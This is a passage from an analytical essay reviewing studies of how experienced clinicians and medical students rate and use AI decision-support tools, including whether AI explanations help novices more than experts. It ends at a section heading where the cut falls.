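An experienced radiologist may also distrust a new AI tool because of an older one. US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, long before modern AI. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) argues that this software mostly generated noise for experienced radiologists, who had to dismiss its many false alarms, while it gave inexperienced radiologists false confidence that led them to miss cancers. A radiologist who used it for ten years had good reason to dislike it, but she may be wrong to give a 2026 system a low rating because of that experience, which today's students don't have.

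### Information the software lacks

A clinician may reject advice because she knows something relevant that the software was not given. *Phronesis of AI in radiology* gives the example of a shadow on a chest X-ray. If the patient has a fever, pneumonia is more likely. If the patient has recently had an anaesthetic or a breathing tube, a radiologist would lean towards atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed. Software that analyses only the image cannot take these facts into account.

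Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such information helps. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the image. Seeing the history brought the radiologists' answers about 4% closer to those of a panel of five specialists.

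Clinicians have useful information that the AI lacks, but the benefit of that information was modest. The best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. Radiologists' answers also did not differ significantly more from the AI's when they saw the patient's history. We would expect a larger difference if they had been discounting the AI mainly because of what they knew about the patient.

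In the study by Mastrianni and colleagues, 12 of the 35 participants ignored the AI's recommendations about blood transfusions and brain surgery, and several of them explained that the recommendations lacked nuance. One surgical attending objected that many such decisions are "based on values and not data". Yet the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when participants had the recommendations and a summary of the patient's data as when they had no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

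Extra information gives experts an advantage over novices only if experience helps them use it. A student at the same bedside can see that the patient looks grey and sweaty, but may not realise what this means. In most experiments, however, everyone sees the same image and the same few lines of history. An expert has little chance to know anything the others don't, so if she rates the AI's advice lower, the reason is probably something else.

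### Mistaking agreement for quality

Clinicians often can't check whether advice is right, so they may judge it by whether it matches their own answer. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* describes two such errors in clinical reasoning and decision-making (CRDM): confirmation bias, where clinicians accept AI output uncritically because it agrees with their intuition, and rejection bias, where they dismiss it without proper thought because it conflicts with their intuition.

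Some evidence for this comes from clinicians. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI's recommendations for assessing patients and deciding how urgently they needed care. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that public officials who deal directly with citizens had a similar preference for AI that confirmed their own judgement.

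Judging advice by agreement would not by itself make experts more negative. In the X-ray example, the expert agrees with the AI on 78% of films and the student agrees with it on about 60%, so on this basis she should like it more than he does. Her opinion will be lower only if she reacts more strongly to each disagreement, as the people who claimed more expertise did.

A stronger reaction can also be reasonable. The table shows how likely the 85%-accurate AI is to be right in each situation, again assuming the errors are independent.

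| | AI agrees with the reader | AI disagrees with the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, right on 90% of films | 98% | 39% |
| Student, right on 65% of films | 91% | 75% |

When the AI's answer contradicts their own, the expert should lose much more trust in it than the student should. The reaction Bashkirova and Krpan found may therefore be partly reasonable, if the people who claimed more expertise really had it. It becomes a distortion when it is stronger than the expert's own accuracy warrants.

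Agreement can also lead an expert to overrate a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1, and the AI reports a finding that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the finding came from separate evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. But if it came from the same shadow she had already noticed, the chance would stay near 80%.

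When the clinician and the AI are both wrong, their agreement can reinforce a mistaken diagnosis, which Rosenbacke (2025) calls a false confirmation error. An expert who makes this error has no reason to lower her opinion of the tool, because its advice seems right to her.

### Responsibility and reputation

A clinician might also avoid AI advice because colleagues could think less of her for using it. Yang and colleagues found a large penalty for using AI in their experiment with 276 clinicians from one US health system. They all read about a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was always the same, but the physician's use of generative AI varied.

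| How the physician used generative AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The fall in rated skill from 5.93 to 3.79 is about four times the half-point label gap in the X-ray experiment. The skill score averaged two answers, one about how the physician managed the patient and one about whether the new drug was appropriate. These answers were closely correlated, so the clinicians probably thought less of the recommendation too, although it had not changed.

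On average, the clinicians rated AI's value for making an assessment accurate at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for their own institution at 4.96. A doctor could therefore respect a tool's advice and still have good reason not to be seen relying on it.

But this experiment doesn't show that the penalty is specific to AI. No version described a physician who relied on a colleague or a textbook, and Yang and colleagues note that people who seek advice of any kind can seem less competent. The experiment also used a single case, and only a small fraction of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list took part.

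Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the penalty grows with experience either. Participants had been in practice for anywhere from five years or less to more than 25, but the paper doesn't report whether the senior ones gave lower ratings. The experiment also didn't vary the seniority of the physician in the story. A consultant may have more reputation to lose than a junior doctor, although in surveys students felt more threatened by AI.

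Responsibility can also make clinicians more likely to follow AI advice. Participants in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues worried that going against a recommendation could make their team distrust them or lead to legal consequences. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. If juniors feel this pressure more than seniors do, they will follow AI advice more often without necessarily having a higher opinion of it.

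### Caution or poorer use of the evidence?

Someone may be slow to accept AI advice because they want more evidence before making any decision that involves AI, or because they use the available evidence less well. To separate these possibilities, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed both participants' answers and their response times. The 92 participants were recruited online and were not clinicians.

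In two experiments, participants looked at X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet, each with advice that a bone was or was not fractured, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block of images. In the other block, it supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 60–67% of the time.

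The model assumes that evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately while a person looks at the image. The person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. An AI label could affect this process in several ways, and each would leave a different pattern in the data:

| Effect of the AI label | Speed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence needed for either answer | Slower | Same or slightly more accurate |
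| More evidence needed to agree, but not to disagree | Slower to agree | Fewer agreements, whether the advice is right or wrong |
| Evidence for the right answer builds up more slowly | Slower | Less accurate |

In the first experiment, people took 90 milliseconds longer over AI advice but agreed with it just as often. The model that fitted best had higher thresholds for AI advice, while evidence built up at the same rate for both sources. For agreeing with correct advice, the threshold rose from 3.51 to 3.90 and evidence built up at 4.01 units per second. The extra time should therefore be about:

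(3.90 − 3.51) ÷ 4.01 ≈ 0.10 seconds

This is close to the delay the researchers observed. In the second experiment the delay was 47 milliseconds, and the rates were again about the same. People agreed slightly less with the AI than with the radiologists, but only for correct advice that there was no fracture (88% against 92%).

The AI label seems to have made people more cautious without making them read the X-rays any worse. But this effect was small, and a general tendency to agree with advice, whatever its source, was 5 to 30 times as large. The rise in thresholds was also less certain in the second experiment. Van Maanen and colleagues did not check whether participants believed the labels.

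Since the participants were not clinicians, the experiments can't show whether experience makes people more cautious about AI. But researchers could apply the same analysis to radiologists and students. If radiologists had a general reluctance to accept AI, they would need more evidence to agree with it even when it was right. If they were just better at the task, evidence for the correct answer would build up faster, and they would quickly accept good advice and reject bad advice.

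### Which causes distort an expert's rating?

Each cause would show up differently when an expert rates a decision-support tool:

| Cause | What her ratings would look like | Effect on her evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only her own reasons | Low for any adviser who disagrees with her, human or AI | Distorts it |
| Confidence | Low for any adviser, especially on cases where she feels sure | Distorts it if she is less accurate than she thinks |
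| Noticing more mistakes | Low when the advice is wrong, but not when it is right | Improves it |
| Information the software lacks | Low when the advice conflicts with relevant facts about the patient | Improves it |
| Mistaking agreement for quality | High when the advice matches her answer, even if both are wrong | Distorts it if she trusts her own answer too much |
| Responsibility and reputation | Low for AI whether it is right or wrong, especially if colleagues can see that she used it | Distorts her view of the advice, but may be a sound reason not to use the tool |

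One rating can reflect several of these reasons. For example, a radiologist who gives a tool 3 out of 7 may have taken off three points for false alarms that she correctly identified and one because she would be embarrassed to tell a colleague she had relied on it. Only the deduction for embarrassment is unfair to the tool's advice, but the score doesn't show why she took off each point.

Most of the distorting causes also apply to human advice. An expert who overrates her own reasons or skill will undervalue a colleague's advice too, so neither habit is algorithm aversion. Concern for reputation and bad memories of older software more plausibly explain why the radiologists rated Dr. Johnson half a point above CHEST-AI, because both could lower the rating of an AI without affecting that of a human radiologist who gave the same advice.

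## Do AI explanations affect novices and experts differently?

Developers add explanations to medical AI partly because a doctor who disagrees with an AI often sees only its conclusion. In experiments so far, explanations have made members of the public and medical students more likely to follow AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians seem to be misled less often. But few experiments have given novices and experts the same task both with and without explanations, so there is less evidence that the explanations themselves affect the two groups differently.

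### Skin diagnosis by members of the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The paper was published in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. The figures below are from the December 2025 preprint.

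The members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They answered twice for each photograph, once with an AI's help and once without. The AI was right on ten of the 12 and wrong on two. Each person received one of four forms of help, chosen at random:

- The prediction alone, with the AI's level of confidence.
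- The prediction with a heat map of the image.
- The prediction with three similar images that had the same diagnosis.
- The prediction with a short list of reasons in plain language.

A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons for it. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's result in the prompt and asked it to explain that result, so when the classifier was wrong, they were asking GPT-4V to justify a mistake.

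AI help raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, and accuracy on melanomas barely changed. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for each form of help.

| Form of help | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
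| With text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The AI's correctness made a difference of 34.5 points for people who saw text and 23.2 points for people who saw only the prediction. A gap this large between the two groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.032), although text did not differ significantly from the prediction alone in either of the last two columns. Most of the harm came from the wrong prediction itself, which lowered performance by 14.6 points even without an explanation.

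Whether text is worth adding depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with the prediction alone, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost a further 6.5 when it was wrong. It therefore raises overall accuracy if the AI is right on more than this share of images:

6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%

This assumes that people would follow a worse AI just as readily. It also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, though patients would consider a missed melanoma worse.

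Even poor explanations could persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 9 to 12 points more from text than from heat maps or similar images. With good explanations, text had no clear advantage. In one case, the AI wrongly labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text explanation was that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and someone without medical training would have had little basis for deciding it wasn't enough here.

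### Did physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

The physicians, who had been in practice for an average of six years, had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI's help and about 33% of the time with it.

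The next table shows the physicians' improvement in percentage points.

| Form of help | First diagnosis correct | One of three diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This is true of the first column, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and text could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 21). In the second column, clinicians did best with heat maps. The physicians clearly didn't get the large benefit from text that the public did, but it is less certain that text made their performance worse.

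When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of help, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. However, only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct, so their accuracy could not fall much. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with a wrong prediction. If they were as accurate on those images as on the rest, all 153 physicians together made only about 44 correct first diagnoses that bad advice could have changed (153 × 2.5 × 0.115). The public started at about 70% accuracy, which could fall much further.

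The physicians may also have avoided harm because they didn't follow the AI very much. If they had copied its prediction every time, about 79% of their first diagnoses would have been correct, instead of 33%. Some of them probably listed the AI's answer second or third, since about 60% of their lists included the right diagnosis. Even so, they lost many more correct answers by being cautious than they could have saved, as did the experienced dermatologists who rarely deferred to a more accurate AI.

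The two groups also saw different images, used different AI models and answered different kinds of questions. The public could get half the answers right by guessing because they chose between two options, unlike the physicians, who typed a diagnosis from memory. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies are not directly comparable. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference between the public and the physicians is due to expertise.

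### Medical students on the same task

The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes for a fairer comparison. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only on images where the AI was right. After adjustment for age, knowledge of skin disease and other traits, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

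Columbia DBMI says this resilience increases directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's figures don't show a steady increase. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were about 16 points less likely to be deferential. Those with five to 10 years, or more than 20, were not detectably different.

The measure also confuses deference with lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and is right on 11.5% of images. If the AI is wrong on two images, the chance that she gets both of them wrong as well is:

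(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 78%

She would then count as deferential if she got any other image right, even though she never took the AI's advice. A student who knows less dermatology is even more likely to be misclassified. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential members of the public were less accurate without AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others). People who are bad at the task will tend to fail on the images the AI gets wrong, whether or not they defer to it. Counting how often each person changed an answer to match the AI would avoid this problem.

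If the students did defer more, doing so was probably sensible. The AI was much more accurate than anyone in either group, so a student who followed it more often than a physician did would usually have made more correct diagnoses.

Deference also depended on whether participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Half did, and half answered first. Among physicians who received text, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or the public, which weakens the case for making clinicians commit to an answer first.

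### Students who gave up correct diagnoses

*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, offers a cleaner test of how explanations affect novices. The researchers recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 clinical cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and could divide the points again. Students earned more for putting more points on the correct diagnosis, and their accuracy also increased a donation to patients. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw the AI's clinical reasoning along with its advice.

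The table shows the average probability that students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |

The effects for the first two rows are smaller in the paper's abstract, at 4.3 and −4.6 points. With either set of figures, explanations helped overall because the AI was usually right. With the table's figures, the gain outweighs the loss whenever the AI is right in more than about 44% of cases.

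The harm fell mainly on students whose first diagnosis was correct. Before the AI gave them wrong advice, these students put an average of 79.9% on the correct diagnosis. Unexplained advice reduced this to 35.7%, and explained advice reduced it to 21.3%, which is 14.4 points lower. The paper's introduction describes this 14.4-point loss as falling on people who were unsure, but the results give that figure for the students who were initially correct. The loss is about a third of the 44 points these students lost to unexplained wrong advice.

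Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change in confidence. Suppose a student thinks there is a 40% chance of appendicitis, and the AI then recommends appendicitis. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, she should raise her estimate to about 88%. If she raises it to 95% instead, she is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

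On this measure, students without explanations behaved as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. The students already relied on the AI too much, and explanations increased their reliance by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Showing several diagnoses with probabilities, instead of a single recommendation, did not prevent the harm.

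All the participants were students near the end of medical school, although the paper often calls them physicians. The results therefore show how explanations affect people at that stage, but not whether 20 years of practice would have protected them.

### When the explained advice is correct

Gaube and colleagues' 2023 chest X-ray experiment compared the effect of explanations across levels of expertise on one task. Participants received advice either with or without an explanation, which was a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The analysis covered six X-rays, all with correct advice.

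The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.042), which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The paper's title says that non-task experts benefit, and this is a fair summary of the first result. But as with the rating gap in the group's 2021 experiment, these two results don't show that the groups differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2, so a rough comparison is:

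difference = 5.7 − 3.4 = 2.3

standard error = √(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.6

A difference of this size would appear about half the time even if the marks helped both groups equally. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. Explanations may therefore help people when a case is difficult for them, and fewer X-rays are difficult for a radiologist.

This experiment also labelled the advice as coming from an AI or from a human radiologist, but this time the radiologists rated the two almost identically (0.02 points higher for AI, out of 7). They were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as AI. Both results are evidence against a stable anti-AI prejudice among radiologists. The abstract reports that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the overall difference was 0.03 points and far from significant (p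 = 0.77).

Because the advice was always right, the experiment can't show whether misplaced marks would have misled one group more than the other. The results from students and the public suggest that expertise should matter most when the marks are misplaced.

In a smaller study of lung cancer, both experts and non-experts improved with AI help. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes how 10 lung cancer specialists and 10 other doctors predicted whether a patient's disease would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's predictions and feature weights. The specialists' detection rate rose from 68% to 83%, and the other doctors' from 77% to 90%. Everyone received the predictions and explanations together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

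### Ten clinicians with ten different responses

Even among people in the same job, an explanation can help one and hinder another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in England to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The clinicians did this for 65 images on their own, then with an AI's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations showed which parts of its training images the AI was comparing with parts of each ultrasound image.

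The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Six participants became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the four wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's output, and they stopped looking at its estimates. Two others agreed with the AI on every image, with or without explanations.

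Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit from the explanations. But with only ten participants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach significance, so Nicolson and colleagues could have missed a substantial effect of experience. The explanations also always came in the third and last round, so some participants may have improved through practice or got worse through boredom. A group that did the third round without explanations would have shown how much.

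These experienced clinicians were not experts in this task. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements, and nobody had trained them to judge age by eye. They had also never used heat maps to analyse images. An explanation based on visual resemblance gave them little to check against their usual method, and several said they found it confusing.

### Why the effect might reverse

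An expert can test an explanation, while a novice may have to believe it. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of the cases where it diagnoses melanoma, and its explanation always mentions an irregular border. The border really is irregular in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. An expert can look at the border and revise her view of the diagnosis:

border irregular: (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 90% chance that the AI is right

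border regular: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40% chance that the AI is right

A novice who can't judge borders and believes what he reads will think each of the AI's answers has a 90% chance of being right. The explanation helps the expert decide when to trust the AI, but only makes the novice trust it more. The students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues behaved much like this novice.

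Xu similarly says in the Columbia article that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them." A review of earlier work in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* also concludes that how much an explanation helps depends largely on whether people can use it to verify the AI's answer.

But this account fits Xu's physicians less well than it seems to. They named the right condition first on only about one image in nine, so they had limited knowledge to check an explanation against. Wrong predictions also didn't harm their performance when the AI gave no explanation, so checking its reasons can't be why they resisted those predictions.

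Explanations could also hinder experts even when the AI is right. Research on teaching has found a similar pattern, in which guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or do harm, as they learn more. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. Trainee electricians, for example, at first learned better from circuit diagrams with written explanations, but after more training they did better with the diagrams alone. Researchers usually attribute this to limited working memory. A beginner needs the explanation to understand the diagram, while a more advanced trainee has to put effort into reading what she already knows and matching it to her own understanding.

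Some clinicians expect AI explanations to work this way. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people." One of the sonographers wrote that the only explanation they needed was proof that the algorithm was accurate.

The figures from Xu and colleagues are in the direction the expertise reversal effect predicts. In their statistical models, when the AI was right, the public gained about 5 points more with text than with the prediction alone, while physicians gained about 10 points less. Neither difference is significant, but the 15-point gap between them is slightly larger than chance would usually produce (by a rough calculation, the standard error is 7 and p ≈ 0.04). The two groups did different tasks, however, which could also explain the gap. In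 the X-ray experiment, where both groups did the same task, the effect did not reverse, and the marks seemed to help the radiologists too, though less.

No study described here set out to test the expertise reversal effect. A proper test would give novices and experts the same cases, with and without explanations, and estimate whether the benefit of explanations changes with expertise. It would also measure mental effort, which Nicolson and colleagues did not record but suspect was a problem for the sonographers. Xu and colleagues already have much of what this test needs, since their students and physicians did the same task with the same four forms of help.

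Textbook explanations are normally correct, so research on teaching offers little evidence about explanations that support a wrong diagnosis. Novices may benefit most from good explanations but also be harmed most by bad ones. If so, the overall effect of explanations on novices depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Most published studies find that clinicians respond well to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of 33 studies and on decisions in 23 of 34. These similar totals don't show that the same explanations produced both benefits, or that the same people experienced both. In one of the studies reviewed, how well clinicians understood an AI's output often differed from how well they thought they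 understood it.

In the skin experiment, text raised physicians' confidence the most, by 3.5 percentage points, but raised their first-diagnosis accuracy the least. The prediction alone raised their accuracy the most and had no significant effect on their confidence, so a researcher who measured only confidence would have picked the wrong form of help.

The one advantage of text for physicians was that those who received it were better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. This could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among the public, text made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

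Dermatologists, who are task experts, also like explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance between forms of AI help. In a later experiment, however, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none.

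In a randomised experiment, 81 members of two neurology societies and 284 members of the public answered questions with advice from a decision-support system. The advice came with one of seven kinds of explanation or with none. The neurology group found decision trees easier to understand than the public did, and preferred them to probability scores. The kind of explanation did not predict how well people performed, but performance was lower among people who found the system more explainable and among those with more experience in neurology. People may have checked the advice less carefully when they felt that they understood it.

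Among the sonographers, however, those who said that the explanations had helped them did tend to become more accurate (the correlation between agreeing with this and the change in error was −0.74, p = 0.014). They gave this opinion after finishing all 65 images, and no question asked beforehand identified who would benefit.

As a group, though, the sonographers' average error fell by nine days over the study, while their agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms at work dropped from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

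## Can students stand in for practising clinicians in explanation studies?

Medical students can often stand in for practising clinicians in studies of whether an explanation is readable, but they are a poor substitute in studies of whether clinicians will notice the AI's mistakes or treat patients better. Their suitability also depends on who the tool is for. A final-year student is a reasonable model of the junior doctor who will use a tool next year, but not of a consultant radiologist.

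Students appeal to researchers because they take part in larger numbers. The skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, had twice as many students as physicians. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study of 131 medical students in Singapore and China, concluded that AI needs "clinically relevant explanations" for healthcare to make the best use of it. This may be right, but students have had little chance to learn what is relevant in a clinic.

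### Who takes part now

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies, which had 34.5 participants on average. Of these, 75 included people with formal medical training, a category that includes students and residents. Only 56 also included people with documented practical experience, such as oncologists or paediatricians.

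The remaining 19 studies did not necessarily rely on students. If a paper described its participants simply as "medical experts", the reviewers counted them only as formally trained. Because of such vague descriptions, it is impossible to tell how many studies relied on students alone.

The review also can't show how often researchers use people with no medical knowledge, because it excluded 18 papers whose participants had no knowledge relevant to the task. Excluding these papers partly explains the high share of medically trained participants.

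Most studies did not record what participants knew about AI. Of the 116 participant groups in the review, only nine had knowledge of both the medical subject and AI. Without that information, comparisons between students and clinicians are hard to interpret. If students read a chart of feature weights better than consultants do, the reason could be a recent statistics course rather than a difference in clinical experience.

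Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed a narrower set of 31 evaluations from leading journals and conferences. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine studies had 30 or more. All the studies recruited people with medical expertise, but this could mean trainees, as in one study that tested explanations on 12 radiology residents.

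Gambetti and colleagues found that in three of the 31 studies, clinicians' experience of the system depended on role or seniority, but not in a consistent way. Less experienced clinicians found one system for diagnosing spinal fractures more mentally demanding. In the experiment with neurology societies, more experienced participants performed worse. If the effect of seniority changes direction from one tool to the next, researchers can't correct a result from students by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

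The survey advises against using lay people to evaluate medical AI. This is sensible for a tool that only doctors will see, but too strict for one that explains a risk to patients. Gambetti and colleagues themselves note that the studies left patients out and argue for including them.

### Medical students and a cancer risk calculator

The study by Rago and colleagues shows what researchers can and cannot learn from students. It used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's cancer risk from 15 pieces of information, including age, smoking and symptoms. The participants read about fictional patients with possible cancer of the stomach or gullet. One was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion and trouble swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk at 31.9%.

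The researchers compared two ways of explaining such a figure. SHAP, a widely used method, averages each factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors. Occlusion-1, a simpler method, changes one factor to the value for a healthy 40-year-old, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much the risk changes. SHAP explanations always came as a chart, while Occlusion-1 explanations came as a chart or text.

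According to the text, difficulty swallowing had increased the 65-year-old's risk by 30.8%, meaning percentage points. Her risk was 31.9%, so without that symptom it would have been 1.1%. The text also gave 28.7 points for her age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking, 11.3 for loss of appetite and −2.2 for her weight. The six figures add up to about 108 points, over three times her total risk. The sum can correctly exceed her risk because the factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them takes away much of the risk. But someone who reads the numbers as shares of the total will misunderstand them.

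Rago and colleagues measured felt comprehension by asking participants to rate how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10. They measured actual comprehension by asking what a factor's percentage meant and offering four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One wrong answer was that the percentage was the factor's share of the risk.

Each participant saw four patients, two with SHAP charts and two with one form of Occlusion-1. The table's figures for the public come from an earlier version of the paper, which had 99 participants rather than 94. The percentages are converted from the published odds.

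| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the correct meaning** | | |
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 25% | 39% |
| **Felt they understood (0–10)** | | |
| SHAP chart | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Only the students who read Occlusion-1 explanations did clearly better than guessing, and most of their answers were still wrong. Yet both groups rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale. A study that collected only these ratings would have missed how poorly the participants performed.

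The test of actual comprehension may have been too hard. Its correct answer for SHAP was "a representative importance of this feature's value relative to the baseline value", followed by a clause about configurations of other features. A student could use the chart sensibly without recognising that description. A more practical question would have been what the woman's risk would be if she could swallow normally.

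Participants also had to identify which factor mattered most, an easier question. For low-risk patients, students answered correctly 70% of the time with SHAP charts and 88% with Occlusion-1 charts, compared with 46% and 57% for the public. With text, the difference disappeared (89% for students and 90% for the public). Small bars made some of the low-risk charts hard to read, which may have exaggerated the students' advantage. Still, whether one group can replace another seems to depend partly on the format, since on this question the public could have replaced the students with text but not with charts.

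The trust results are not good evidence that the public and the students need different explanations. Of the two Occlusion-1 formats, the public trusted only the text significantly more than SHAP charts, while the students trusted only the charts significantly more. But the gaps between the groups were only about 0.2 points out of 10, with standard errors of about 0.3, so chance could easily account for them.

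### Why students and not GPs?

Rago and colleagues do not say why they chose students, but cost seems the most likely reason. They recruited through university mailing lists, gave each student a £10 voucher, and say that their resources determined the size of the study.

GPs would have been the natural comparison, since they decide whether to refer patients with these symptoms. The fictional patients came from an earlier experiment with GPs by Pálfi and colleagues, in which a simple chart of the factors' weights did not make GPs trust or follow the calculator more. The researchers suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand. If so, the students' confusion may be quite representative of GPs.

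The larger limitation is that no participant had to decide whether to refer a patient. The students only had to rate the explanation. UK guidelines set the threshold for an urgent cancer referral at a 3% risk, and one of the fictional patients had a risk of 2.5%. A GP would have to decide whether his weight loss and abdominal pain justified a referral anyway.

Even GPs' ratings can change without changing their decisions. Rago and colleagues describe another study in which seeing QCancer's estimate changed GPs' inclination to refer 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. A student's opinion of an explanation is an even less direct guide to whether a GP would refer a patient.

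### Choosing participants by skill

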